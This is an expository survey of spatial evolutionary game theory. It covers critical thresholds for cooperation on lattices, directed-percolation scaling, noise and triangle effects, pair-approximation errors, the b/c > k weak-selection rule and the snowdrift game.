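Cooperation here spreads much like an infection, because a player can copy it only from a neighbour. In the contact process, a simple model of an epidemic on a lattice, infected cells infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. An infection that spreads too slowly dies out and cannot start again by itself. The contact process belongs to the directed percolation class, a large group of models named after the way a liquid seeps through a porous material in one direction, which stands for time.

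Models in the same class share the way in which the surviving share ρ approaches zero:

ρ ∝ (T_c − T)^β

Here T_c is the critical temptation and β is a critical exponent. *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* lists β as about 0.583 for directed percolation in two dimensions. With this value, halving the distance to T_c reduces the share of cooperators to about two thirds of its previous value. In a theory that ignores spatial patterns, β is 1, and the same step would halve the share.

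Szabó and Tőke measured β = 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. Both values agree with directed percolation and clearly rule out β = 1. For defectors at the lower threshold, they found a less precise 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5. The data for that threshold showed no power law at K = 0.1, which they attribute to the gangs' behaviour depending very unevenly on T when noise is low. Hauert and Szabó later found 0.57 ± 0.03 for the extinction of cooperators in the donation game.

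A single exponent with a 5% error is modest evidence, because other classes of transition can have similar values. Villegas and Meloni (2026) ran a stricter test in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*. They placed one cooperator among defectors on triangular lattices of up to 4096 × 4096 players, set the payoffs exactly at the threshold and tracked the cooperator's descendants. Three quantities changed as powers of time.

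| Power of time | Measured | Directed percolation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance that any cooperators survive | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.4505 |
| Growth in the average number of cooperators | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.2295 |
| Growth in the squared radius of surviving clusters | 1.135 ± 0.002 | 1.1325 |

They kept T at 1.1 and varied S, and found the threshold at S = 0.0375, just inside the Snowdrift game. The result is therefore evidence about the type of transition, but it provides little evidence about how much temptation cooperators can survive in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

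There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. Janssen and Grassberger conjectured that a model belongs to the directed percolation class if it meets four conditions, which *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists:

- the transition is continuous and leads into a single absorbing state;
- one positive quantity, such as the share of cooperators, describes it;
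- interactions have a short range;
- the model has no special features, such as extra symmetries or fixed random differences between sites.

The review describes the conjecture as unproven but well supported by simulations. The game has two absorbing states, which seems to violate the first condition. But when T is above 1, a few defectors in a population of cooperators tend to multiply, so a population that is running out of cooperators can reach only the state where everyone defects.

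The exponents do not indicate where the threshold lies. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, notes that small changes in the updating rule generally move the threshold without changing the exponents. Directed percolation describes how cooperators die out once T is close to its critical value, whatever that value is.

The threshold T_c is hard to measure because fluctuations, the distance over which players' strategies are correlated, and the time a population needs to settle all grow without limit as the temptation T approaches it. Near the threshold, cooperators on a small lattice can die out by chance at a temptation they would survive on a larger one. Szabó and Fáth report that accurate measurements with only 1% cooperators could take weeks on a PC of the time.

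### Without self-interaction

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki repeated the analysis in 2005 without self-interaction and got much lower thresholds. They used the same copying rule and four neighbours, on square lattices up to 2,000 cells wide. The critical temptation was highest near K = 0.32 and fell to 1 as K approached zero or infinity.

Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, put the peak at T = 1.078 ± 0.001. Even at the best noise level, cooperators on this lattice therefore survive only if exploiting a cooperator yields a payoff less than 8% higher than mutual cooperation does. Szabó and Fáth found that at T = 1.03, cooperators survive only when the noise level K is between 0.084 and 1.151.

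Cooperators do even worse in the donation game, because they also lose c to every defecting neighbour. At K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators die out once r, the cost divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation, exceeds 0.0211. They summarise this by saying that benefits must exceed costs by a factor of 20, but r = 0.0211 corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 48.

#### How much self-interaction explains

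The 1998 and 2005 models have the same lattice, payoffs, copying rule and one-at-a-time updating. Self-interaction is the only important difference, so it must account for nearly all of the gap.

| Square lattice, four neighbours | With self-interaction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators die out above, at K = 0.1 | 1.8472 | slightly more than 1.036 |
| Cooperators die out above, at K = 0.5 | 1.6644 | at most 1.078 |
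| Defectors die out below | 1.2687 (K = 0.5) | 0.952 (K = 0.4) |

The value of 1.036 comes from a pattern that Szabó and Fáth show as an example of cooperators close to extinction. Self-interaction thus adds about 0.8 to the critical temptation at K = 0.1. It has a much smaller effect in the deterministic model with four neighbours, where it moves the range of constant change from 4/3–3/2 to 5/3–2.

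The effect may be so large because self-interaction helps new cooperators at the tip of a growing cluster. A new cooperator there often has only one cooperating neighbour. Without self-interaction it scores 1, less than the T that a defector gets from a single cooperator, so it loses to every defector that touches the cluster. With self-interaction it scores 2, and it beats a defector with one cooperating neighbour whenever T is below 2. Even an isolated pair of cooperators can then survive and spread.

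Without self-interaction, the lower threshold stays between T = 0.940 and T = 1 at every noise level. When T is below 1, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The finding that mistakes can eliminate defectors at T > 1 therefore depends on self-interaction, at least on this lattice.

### Why some noise helps

It is surprising that cooperators on the square lattice do worst when players make no mistakes. A 2×2 block among defectors looks safe, since each cooperator in it scores 2 and each defector beside it scores T. But the block gets into trouble as soon as it starts to grow. These are the scores after one defector has copied a cooperator, with cooperators in bold:

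| | | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | T | 0 | 0 |
| T | **1** | 2T | 0 |
| T | **3** | **2** | T |
| T | **2** | **2** | T |
| 0 | T | T | 0 |

Because the block has grown, the defector to the right of the newcomer now touches two cooperators and scores 2T. The cooperator below that defector, at the block's corner, scores only 2. Without noise, the defector never copies this cooperator, but the cooperator copies the defector if it happens to pick that neighbor, and the block can then break up.

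If the defector with 2T made the mistake of copying the corner, the cluster would become a 2×3 block in which everyone scores at least 2 and no defector outside scores more than T. How likely that is depends on K. At T = 1.05, the probabilities are as follows:

| | K = 0.02 | K = 0.3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defector with 1.05 copies a cooperator with 2 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| A defector with 2.1 copies a cooperator with 2 | 0.7% | 42% | 49.8% |

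With moderate noise, small differences in score have little effect on imitation, but large ones still have a strong effect. When T is just above 1, many of the defectors' advantages are small, like the 0.1 in the second row, while cooperators in clusters often lead by close to a whole point. At K = 0.3, the cooperators' lead still strongly affects who copies whom, while the defectors' lead has little effect. At K = 10, neither lead has much effect.

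*Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006) also attributes the benefit of noise to players occasionally copying lower-scoring cooperators. Szabó and Fáth compare the effect to coherence resonance, in which a system responds most strongly to an intermediate amount of noise. They cite a study by Matjaž Perc, who kept K very low and added random amounts to the payoffs instead. Cooperation again peaked at an intermediate level of randomness.

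At the other extreme, when noise is very high, copying hardly depends on payoffs. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) examines this limit for a related game, in which players contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared out. It finds no range of payoffs in which cooperators and defectors coexist.

### The role of triangles

The need for noise disappears on some lattices. Szabó and colleagues compared three lattices on which each player has four neighbours. The square lattice has no triangles (groups of three players who are all neighbours of each other). The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch at their corners, so each player belongs to two of them. In the third lattice, players form groups of four who are all linked to each other, and each player has one further link to another group.

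On the Kagome lattice, the critical temptation was 3/2 when players imitated without mistakes (K = 0) and fell steadily towards 1 as mistakes became more frequent (higher K).

To explain this, Vukov and colleagues start with one triangle of cooperators among defectors. Each cooperator scores 2. One of them, V, also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members, X and Y, are defectors. The group of cooperators then grows in two steps.

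1. X and Y each score T, which is less than V's 2 as long as T is below 2. Sooner or later one of them, say X, copies V.
2. X now scores only 1 and may soon switch back. Meanwhile Y touches both V and X and scores 2T, but V has gained a cooperating neighbour and scores 3. If T is below 3/2, Y copies V when it picks it.

V, X and Y then form a new triangle of cooperators, which is as stable as the first and can spread in the same way.

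The square lattice fails at the second step. The newcomer still raises one cooperator's score to 3 and one defector's to 2T, but these two are not neighbours, so the defector can compare itself only with cooperators who score less than it does. In a triangle, the defector and the cooperator who gain from the newcomer are always neighbours.

At some values of T below 3/2, cooperators still do not take over the whole Kagome lattice. Where two branches of cooperating triangles meet, a defector between them can exploit both and score too highly to imitate the cooperators in either. These blockages keep defectors in the population.

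The lattice of four-player groups has even more triangles around each player than the Kagome lattice, but its critical temptation is close to that of the square lattice and also falls to 1 without noise. This is because neighboring groups are joined by only a single link. When a defector copies a cooperator in a neighboring group of cooperators, it scores 1, while the three defectors in its own group score T each. Those three have no link to the cooperator it copied, so they have no reason to start cooperating.

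Szabó and colleagues conjecture that, under this rule, cooperation survives at zero noise only on networks where overlapping triangles form a connected path through the whole lattice. The triangular and Moore lattices have such paths and behave like the Kagome lattice. The honeycomb and simple cubic lattices have no triangles, and cooperators die out on them as K approaches zero. The conjecture rests on simulations and has at least one exception, a row of players each linked to the two nearest on each side.

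The effect of triangles also seems to be specific to two-player games. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) reports that in public goods games, playing in larger groups removes the optimal noise level even on lattices without triangles.

### Why the pair approximation gives 2

The pair approximation estimates the critical temptation without simulations. It tracks how often two neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and multiplies these frequencies to estimate the frequencies of larger patterns. For the square lattice at zero noise, it predicts a critical temptation of 2, but the correct value is 1. In the donation game at K = 0.1, it gives a limit on r of 0.290, almost 14 times the simulated value of 0.0211.

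The approximation treats the other neighbours of two linked players as unrelated. But as a 2×2 block of cooperators grows, the defector that threatens it scores 2T because it touches two members of the same cluster. Multiplying pair frequencies gives the wrong weight to such patterns. The predicted value of 2 matches the comparison for an isolated 2×2 block, where cooperators score 2 and defectors T, but leaves out the defector that scores 2T at the next step.

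Hauert and Szabó attribute the error to closed loops of neighbours and small clusters, which the pair approximation cannot represent. Loops cannot be the whole explanation, because Vukov and colleagues found that the critical temptation still fell to 1 at zero noise when they simulated a random graph with four neighbours per player and almost no short loops. Calculations for groups of five and eight players gave the wrong zero-noise limit on this graph, and only groups of eleven gave the right one. On the square lattice, 2×2 and 3×3 groups are enough. The pair approximation therefore also leaves out how strategies are arranged over longer distances.

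The pair approximation also gives the same answer for every network with four neighbours per player, including the Kagome and square lattices. Its errors shrink as the noise K rises, so it is more useful under weak selection.

### Random graphs and evolving noise

On the same random graph, cooperators survived at higher temptations than on the square lattice, and the highest temptation they could survive peaked near K = 0.37. This reverses the result under imitate-the-best, where Segovia-Martin found more cooperation on the Moore lattice than on a random graph at most temptations below 5/3. Vukov and colleagues argue that loops hinder the growth of cooperator clusters, because branches of the same cluster meet and trap defectors who exploit both. Of the four networks they compared, a random one built from triangles that share single players did best at low noise, and the random graph without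 triangles did best once K exceeded about 0.4.

The extinction of cooperators also differs on random graphs, where their share falls linearly as T approaches the threshold, so β is 1 instead of 0.58. Under the Fermi rule, then, cooperators benefit from having fixed neighbours, but the flat geometry of a lattice can hurt them.

The modeller usually chooses K. Szolnoki and colleagues instead let it evolve by giving each player its own K, which neighbours could copy in the same way as a strategy. On a square lattice at T = 1.05, a population that began with five values of K had only one left after about 1,000 rounds. That value was slightly lower than the one that produces the most cooperation when all players share the same K.

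This worked only while cooperators and defectors coexisted. When all the starting values of K were in the range where cooperators die out, cooperation soon vanished, every player earned the same, and the remaining values of K spread or disappeared by chance.

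## The rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours

Under the Fermi rule, payoffs have less and less influence on copying as the noise K rises. Much of the mathematical work on network reciprocity assumes that payoffs hardly matter from the start, because this makes exact results possible. The best-known result concerns the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour a benefit b. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation if

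b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours. The ratio must exceed 4 with the von Neumann neighbourhood and 8 with the Moore neighbourhood. This threshold is a floor, so raising b/c helps cooperators. The thresholds for T are ceilings.

### What "favours" means

Each player adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours to get a total P, and its fitness is 1 − w + wP, where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, and selection is weak when w is close to 0. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify assuming weak selection by pointing out that a game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. At w = 0.01, players with total payoffs of 5 and 3 have fitnesses of 1.04 and 1.02, so if they compete for a place, the first wins 50.5% of the time.

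In each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues call this death–birth updating. It can also describe cultural imitation, in which a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour's without considering its own score.

As under the Fermi rule, every finite population ends with only cooperators or only defectors. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is the probability that its descendants take over a population of defectors. If payoffs had no effect and all N players had the same number of neighbours, this probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

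### Three update rules on a ring

The role of the update rule is easiest to see on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken row. These are the payoffs around one end of it:

| Cooperator | Cooperator | Cooperator | Defector | Defector | Defector |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 2b − 2c | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 | 0 |

Under death–birth updating, the boundary can move only when one of the two players beside it dies. If the defector dies, a cooperator with payoff b − 2c competes against a defector with payoff 0. If the cooperator dies, a cooperator with payoff 2b − 2c competes against a defector with payoff b. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c in both cases, so the row of cooperators tends to grow if b/c > 2.

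Birth–death updating reverses the order. A player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The boundary now moves only when one of the two players beside it reproduces. The defector at the boundary earns b and the cooperator earns b − 2c, so the defector earns 2c more however large b is.

Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, again with chances proportional to fitness. Suppose b = 4 and c = 1, so that the payoffs in the table are 6, 6, 2, 4, 0 and 0. The defector at the boundary chooses among a cooperator with 2, itself with 4 and a defector with 0. The cooperator's payoff is the average of the three, so the defector switches a third of the time. The cooperator at the boundary chooses among a cooperator with 6, itself with 2 and a defector with 4, so it also switches a third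 of the time. At b/c = 4 the boundary is therefore equally likely to move either way, and cooperators need a higher ratio to spread.

### More than two neighbours

On a lattice, the descendants of one cooperator split into clusters of many shapes, so such a simple count is not possible. Ohtsuki and colleagues used the pair approximation instead. Their argument for death–birth updating has four steps.

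1. When selection is weak, chance decides nearly every contest. The typical mix of strategies around a player settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much.
2. Let q_CC be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_CD the same probability for a defector's neighbour. A cooperator that replaces a defector has its parent as one cooperating neighbour, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_CD. The replacement therefore creates 1 + (k − 1)q_CD links between cooperators on average. A defector that replaces a cooperator has a defecting parent next to it, so this replacement destroys (k − 1)q_CC such links.
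3. Without selection, the two kinds of replacement are equally common. The number of links between cooperators is then steady when (k − 1)(q_CC − q_CD) = 1. Leaving out one neighbour of each, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has.
4. Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. The player who died was a neighbour of both and gave both the same benefit, so it makes no difference. The cooperator earns b more than the defector from its extra cooperating neighbour, but it pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its lead is b − kc.

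Clustering gives a cooperator one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, whatever the number of neighbours, k. The total cost of helping rises with k, so having few neighbours favours cooperation.

The same count explains why birth–death updating does not favour cooperation on lattices. Here a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and only the cooperator bears a cost. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (2016) that birth–death updating never favours cooperation under weak selection, from any starting arrangement, if all players have the same number of neighbours.

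Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, give a complementary explanation. The most successful players live inside clusters of cooperators, so under birth–death updating their offspring mostly replace other cooperators, and cooperation does not spread.

The Fermi rule also compares two adjacent players, so defectors should have the same advantage under it when selection is weak. This fits the finding that the critical temptation falls to 1 as K grows without limit.

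For imitation updating, the pair approximation gives the condition b/c > k + 2. Players with high payoffs are less likely to give up their strategy under this updating rule, and defectors at a boundary earn more than the cooperators beside them. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that imitation is equivalent to death–birth updating if every player is also linked to itself. This link adds two to k because both of its ends are at the same player.

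They also compare their result with Hamilton's rule from kin selection, under which altruism can evolve if b/c > 1/r, where r is the relatedness between individuals. In the death–birth rule, 1/k takes the place of r.

### Tracing ancestors

The pair approximation gave a badly wrong value for the critical temptation on the square lattice at zero noise, so its result here needs an independent check. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) provides that check with a calculation that is exact for weak selection on any network.

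One way to derive the rule is to trace strategies backwards in time. Without selection, each player inherited its strategy from a random neighbour, who did the same, so a player's line of ancestors is a random walk on the network. Two players have the same strategy if their lines have met since the first cooperator appeared. Let t_n be the average time until two lines meet when they start at the two ends of an n-step random walk. The larger t_n is, the longer the players at the two ends have different strategies.

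Under death–birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away, on the other side of the empty place. Its own neighbours are one step away, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. Selection favours cooperation if

b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂

The left side is the benefit a cooperator gains by being closer to other cooperators than its competitor is. The right side is the cooperator's extra cost, which depends on how long the competitor is a defector.

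When every player has k neighbours, the times are simple. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists them as

t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2, t₃ = N + N/k − 3

The number of neighbours enters only through the probability 1/k that a walk is back at its starting point after two steps. Cooperation therefore needs a ratio above

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, credit this formula to two papers from 2007, one by Taylor and colleagues and one by Lehmann and colleagues. For imitation updating, Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved a condition that can be rearranged as

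(b/c)* = [(k + 2)(N − 1) − k]/(N − 2k − 2)

| Players | Death–birth, k = 4 | Death–birth, k = 8 | Imitation, k = 4 | Imitation, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.26 | 9.33 | 6.56 | 11.98 |
| 500 | 4.05 | 8.23 | 6.10 | 10.34 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 8.01 | 6.01 | 10.02 |
| No limit | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The correction matters most when the number of neighbours, k, is large relative to the population size, N. Under death–birth updating, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation when k is at least N/2. A well-mixed population is the extreme case, with k = N − 1.

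The finite formula also accounts for the gap between the b/c > k rule and the original simulations. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran the game a million times for each setting at w = 0.01, with 100 or 500 players, and concluded that b/c > k was necessary but not sufficient. The gap was smaller with 500 players. With ten neighbours each, the exact threshold is 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500.

Closed loops do not affect the threshold for the donation game, because the formula depends only on random walks that return to their start within two steps, and a walk around a triangle takes three. A Moore lattice and a random graph with eight neighbours per player therefore have exactly the same threshold, although they differ greatly under the imitate-the-best rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues had expected some error on lattices because the pair approximation assumes a network without closed loops.

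Loops can still matter for other payoffs. In *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak used the pair approximation to predict when a few mutants can spread. In simulations, the predictions were very good on a lattice with three neighbours per player (shortest loop six links), fairly good with four neighbours (four links) and poor with six (three links).

#### How much selection helps

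Chen also proved how far the fixation probability moves from 1/N. For a single cooperator in a large population under death–birth updating, his formula reduces to

fixation probability ≈ 1/N + (w/2)(b − kc)

The last bracket is the cooperator's lead from the pair approximation. With 100 players, four neighbours, w = 0.01 and c = 1, the full formula gives a single cooperator's descendants about a 0.42% chance of taking over the population at b = 3 and 1.34% at b = 5, compared with 1% when payoffs have no effect. Even at b = 5, which is above the threshold, they die out almost 99% of the time.

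The rule gives the condition under which a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of surviving than a mutant whose strategy makes no difference. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes it as the condition for the cooperator to have a chance at all, which is too strong because a cooperator also has a chance below the threshold.

The threshold also does not measure how much cooperators gain when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds it. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking populations by their critical ratios alone. This warning applies to networks in general, but on large networks where everyone has k neighbours, reducing k both lowers the threshold and raises the fixation probability at any given b and c.

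#### When players have different numbers of neighbours

Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed using the average number of neighbours when players have different numbers of neighbours, but this is only a rough guide. Allen and colleagues computed the exact threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 29% of them, no ratio was high enough to favour cooperation. In the rest, the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours.

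A star, in which one hub is linked to everyone else, averages just under two neighbours per player but never favours cooperation. Random walks on it alternate between the hub and the other players, so one step and three steps lead to the same places. t₁ therefore equals t₃, and the cooperators' benefit cancels out.

### From b/c to the temptation T

To compare the rule with the Nowak–May game, one needs a condition for general payoffs. Tarnita and colleagues proved that under weak selection, cooperators do better than defectors if

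σR + S > T + σP

Here "better" means that cooperators are more common than defectors on average in the long run if players occasionally pick a strategy at random. When such random choices are very rare, this is the same as a single cooperator having a higher fixation probability than a single defector. The number σ depends on the network, the update rule and the rate of random choices, but not on the payoffs.

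The proof first shows that the condition is linear in the four payoffs, because weak selection leaves only their first-order effects. It then uses symmetry: if the two strategies swap names, the same condition must describe success for the other one. R and P must therefore have equal weights on opposite sides of the inequality, and so must S and T. The only free parameter is the ratio between the two weights, σ.

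Since σ is the same for every game, the donation game is enough to find it. Its payoffs turn the condition into

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1)

Setting the right-hand side equal to k gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death–birth updating in a large population, and setting it equal to k + 2 gives σ = (k + 3)/(k + 1) for imitation. With the Nowak–May payoffs, where R = 1 and S = P = 0, the condition becomes T < σ.

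| Update rule | Limit on T, k = 4 | Limit on T, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 9/7 ≈ 1.29 |
| Imitation | 7/5 = 1.40 | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| Birth–death | 1 | 1 |

In smaller populations σ is lower. With 100 players and four neighbours, the death–birth limit is 1.61.

Cooperation also collapses at 5/3 on the deterministic Moore lattice, but this is a coincidence. Each player on that lattice has eight neighbours, and at a straight border a cooperator has 5 cooperating neighbours and a defector has 3. The weak-selection limit is (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 5/3 for four neighbours and 9/7 for eight.

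When the donation game with b/c = 4 is rescaled so that R = 1, it has T = 4/3 and S = −1/3, so it is not equivalent to the game with T = 5/3. Both games lie exactly on the boundary σ + S = T, but the negative S in the donation game lowers the limit on T from 5/3 to 4/3.

#### What happens at T = 5/3

Cooperators do not die out at this value. The calculations by Ohtsuki and colleagues give the expected direction of change when a share p of the population cooperates. For four neighbours and the Nowak–May payoffs, it has the sign of

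10(1 − T)p + 5 − T

The expression is zero at p = (5 − T)/[10(T − 1)]. Cooperators tend to increase below this share and decrease above it.

| T | Share at which cooperators settle |
|---|---|
| Below 15/11 ≈ 1.36 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 70% |
| 5/3 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 and above | 0% |

So cooperators stop being the majority at T = 5/3. These shares come from the pair approximation, so they may be inaccurate on a square lattice. They also apply only if the population is so large that even weak selection outweighs chance, which Ohtsuki and Nowak express as Nw being much greater than 1.

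Fixation probabilities show the same pattern. For four neighbours, the general formulas in Ohtsuki and colleagues' supplement imply that a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of size N exceeds the neutral value of 1/N if T is below 25/13, or about 1.92. A single defector's chance exceeds 1/N if T is above 35/23, or about 1.52. Between these values, selection favours whichever strategy is rare.

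The donation game has no such range because the terms that depend on p cancel. The direction of change has the sign of b − kc whether cooperators are rare or common, so one number is enough for the donation game but not for the Nowak–May game.

### Why the thresholds are not interchangeable

Expressing the earlier results for the donation game as benefit-to-cost ratios shows how far apart the thresholds are.

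| Update rule | Neighbours | What happens above the threshold | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth, weak selection | 4 | A single cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N | 4 |
| Death–birth, weak selection | 8 | The same | 8 |
| Imitate-the-best, synchronous | 8 | An isolated 3×3 block survives | 1.6 |
| Imitate-the-best, synchronous | 8 | The block grows | 4 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | 4 | Cooperators persist on a very large lattice | about 48 |

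With eight neighbours, a block of cooperators can grow under the imitate-the-best rule at half the benefit-to-cost ratio that the weak-selection rule, b/c > k, requires. With four neighbours, the Fermi rule requires twelve times the weak-selection ratio. Applying b/c > k would therefore overestimate the ratio needed in the first model and underestimate it in the second.

One reason is the strength of selection. Under the imitate-the-best rule, even the smallest lead in payoff decides which strategy is copied. Under weak selection, the same lead changes the odds by a percent or so, and any cluster can be broken up. The outcome depends on the average over a huge number of almost random replacements, so the shapes of clusters do not appear in the formula.

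The outcomes also differ. A fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over the population, while the critical temptation concerns whether cooperators persist alongside defectors. On a large lattice, the two strategies can coexist for longer than any practical simulation runs, so fixation probabilities give little information about what an observer would see.

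The b/c threshold for cooperators to invade can differ from the threshold for them to take over. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite a model by van Baalen and Rand in which some cells are empty. Without migration, a few cooperators can start to spread in this model if b/c > k²/(k − 1), which is 5.33 for four neighbours. This condition covers only their initial growth, while a fixation probability also depends on what happens afterwards, until the last defector disappears.

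Weak-selection results hold somewhat beyond the limit of w = 0. In simulations by Allen and colleagues on several kinds of network with 100 players, the predicted thresholds were accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. They note that no efficient general method for finding thresholds under selection of arbitrary strength can exist unless P = NP, so researchers mostly have to find strong-selection thresholds by simulation.

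The rule does describe long-run survival in one setting. Durrett distinguishes weak selection, which usually means that w is at most of the order of 1/N, from small selection, where w is small but the population is infinite. For small selection on lattices of three or more dimensions, he proved the σ condition with the same values of σ, counting a strategy as "favoured" if it makes up more than half of the population in the long run.

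For the donation game, Chen reports a stronger result by Cox, Durrett and Perkins. If b/c exceeds k and the lattice starts with infinitely many cooperators, any finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way. On a cubic lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the condition is b/c > 6. The theorem does not cover infinite two-dimensional lattices, but Chen's own result on fixation probabilities holds on finite ones with joined edges.

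## Other payoffs and other networks

Most of the thresholds for T given so far assume that S is 0 and that every player has the same number of neighbours. A different S changes how the payoffs of cooperators and defectors compare at the edge of a cluster. In the snowdrift game, where S is positive, a lattice often has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population.

### When cooperators lose to defectors

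If S is negative, a cooperator loses payoff for each defector it meets, so clusters stop growing at a lower T. With eight neighbours, clusters with straight borders grow when T is below S + 5/3, and with four, 2×2 blocks grow when T is below 2 + 2S. Lowering S by 0.1 therefore lowers the first limit by 0.1 and the second by 0.2.

These limits allow cooperation in only a small part of the Prisoner's Dilemma. T is below the limit in 22% of games with S between −1 and 0 and T between 1 and 2 when players have eight neighbours, and in 25% when they have four. In the donation game, clusters grow only if b/c > 4, with either four or eight neighbours.

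A negative S slows the growth of cooperator clusters but does not weaken a frozen block. The centre of a 3×3 block has no defecting neighbours, so the block's limit of T = 8/3 does not depend on S. Hauert describes a similar case with four neighbours, where clusters with only diagonal edges are stable between T = 1 and 2. The smallest such cluster is a cross of five cooperators. Its centre scores 4, while the highest-scoring defectors nearby touch two of its arms and score 2T.

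Noise removes these frozen clusters and shrinks the range of payoffs at which cooperators can spread. In Hauert's noisiest rule, a player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to their scores. At T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, a cooperator on a straight Moore border scores 4.4 and the defector opposite scores 3.6. This lead moves the whole border under imitate-the-best, but in a proportional contest between the two, the cooperator has only a 55% chance of winning. Cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule.

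Hauert probably still overestimated how well cooperators do under noisy rules. He had warned that his method favours the rarer strategy, and Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez argue in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that his noisy runs were less than a tenth as long as they needed to be. In their own simulations, with 10,000 players and 10,000 rounds, the lattice's benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma practically disappeared under every rule except imitate-the-best.

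That conclusion is about the average over the whole range of S and T, and cooperators can still survive in a small part of that range. Under the Fermi rule with four neighbours, for example, they survive up to T = 1.078 when S is 0, but such a narrow strip hardly affects the average.

Hauert reported that it made almost no difference to his results whether players update together or one at a time, and that the rule for choosing whom to copy mattered far more. Roca and colleagues also criticise him for calling his results almost independent of the update rule, but he was referring to the timing of updates.

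### The snowdrift game

Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Clearing the road gives each of them a benefit b and costs c in total, which they split if both shovel. The payoffs are

R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b, P = 0

Each driver would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck as long as b exceeds c. Dividing by R, with r = c/(2b − c), gives the form that EvoLudo uses:

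R = 1, S = 1 − r, T = 1 + r, P = 0

The formula for r here differs from the one in the donation game, but in both games a larger r means a higher cost relative to the benefit. In a well-mixed population, cooperators settle at a share of S/(S + T − 1), which is 1 − r. They do well when rare because they gain from clearing the road even when the other player is a defector who doesn't help.

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice often reduces this share of cooperators. They used the replicator rule, under which a player copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's lead in score, and never copies a neighbour with a lower score. On a lattice with eight neighbours, cooperation exceeded the well-mixed level only when T was low. At larger values of r cooperators died out, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population.

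#### Why the clusters branch

With n cooperating neighbours out of eight, a cooperator scores n + (8 − n)S and a defector scores nT. The two are equal when n = 8(1 − r). Below this number a player does better by cooperating, and above it by defecting. At r = 0.4 the number is 4.8, and the scores are as follows:

| Position | Cooperating neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 4.8 |
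| Cooperator at the tip of a branch one cell wide | 1 | 5.2 |
| Cooperator in the middle of such a branch | 2 | 5.6 |
| Defector beside a straight branch | 3 | 4.2 |
| Cooperator with only cooperating neighbours | 8 | 8.0 |
| Defector between two parallel branches | 6 | 8.4 |

A lone cooperator scores 4.8 and each defector around it scores 1.4, so the cooperator can spread. A branch of cooperators can also grow at its tip into the area occupied by defectors. But a defector in the gap between two branches outscores every cooperator on the lattice, so the gap tends to stay open and defection can spread from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lone cooperators score 0 or less and thin branches are weak, so cooperators survive only in compact clusters.

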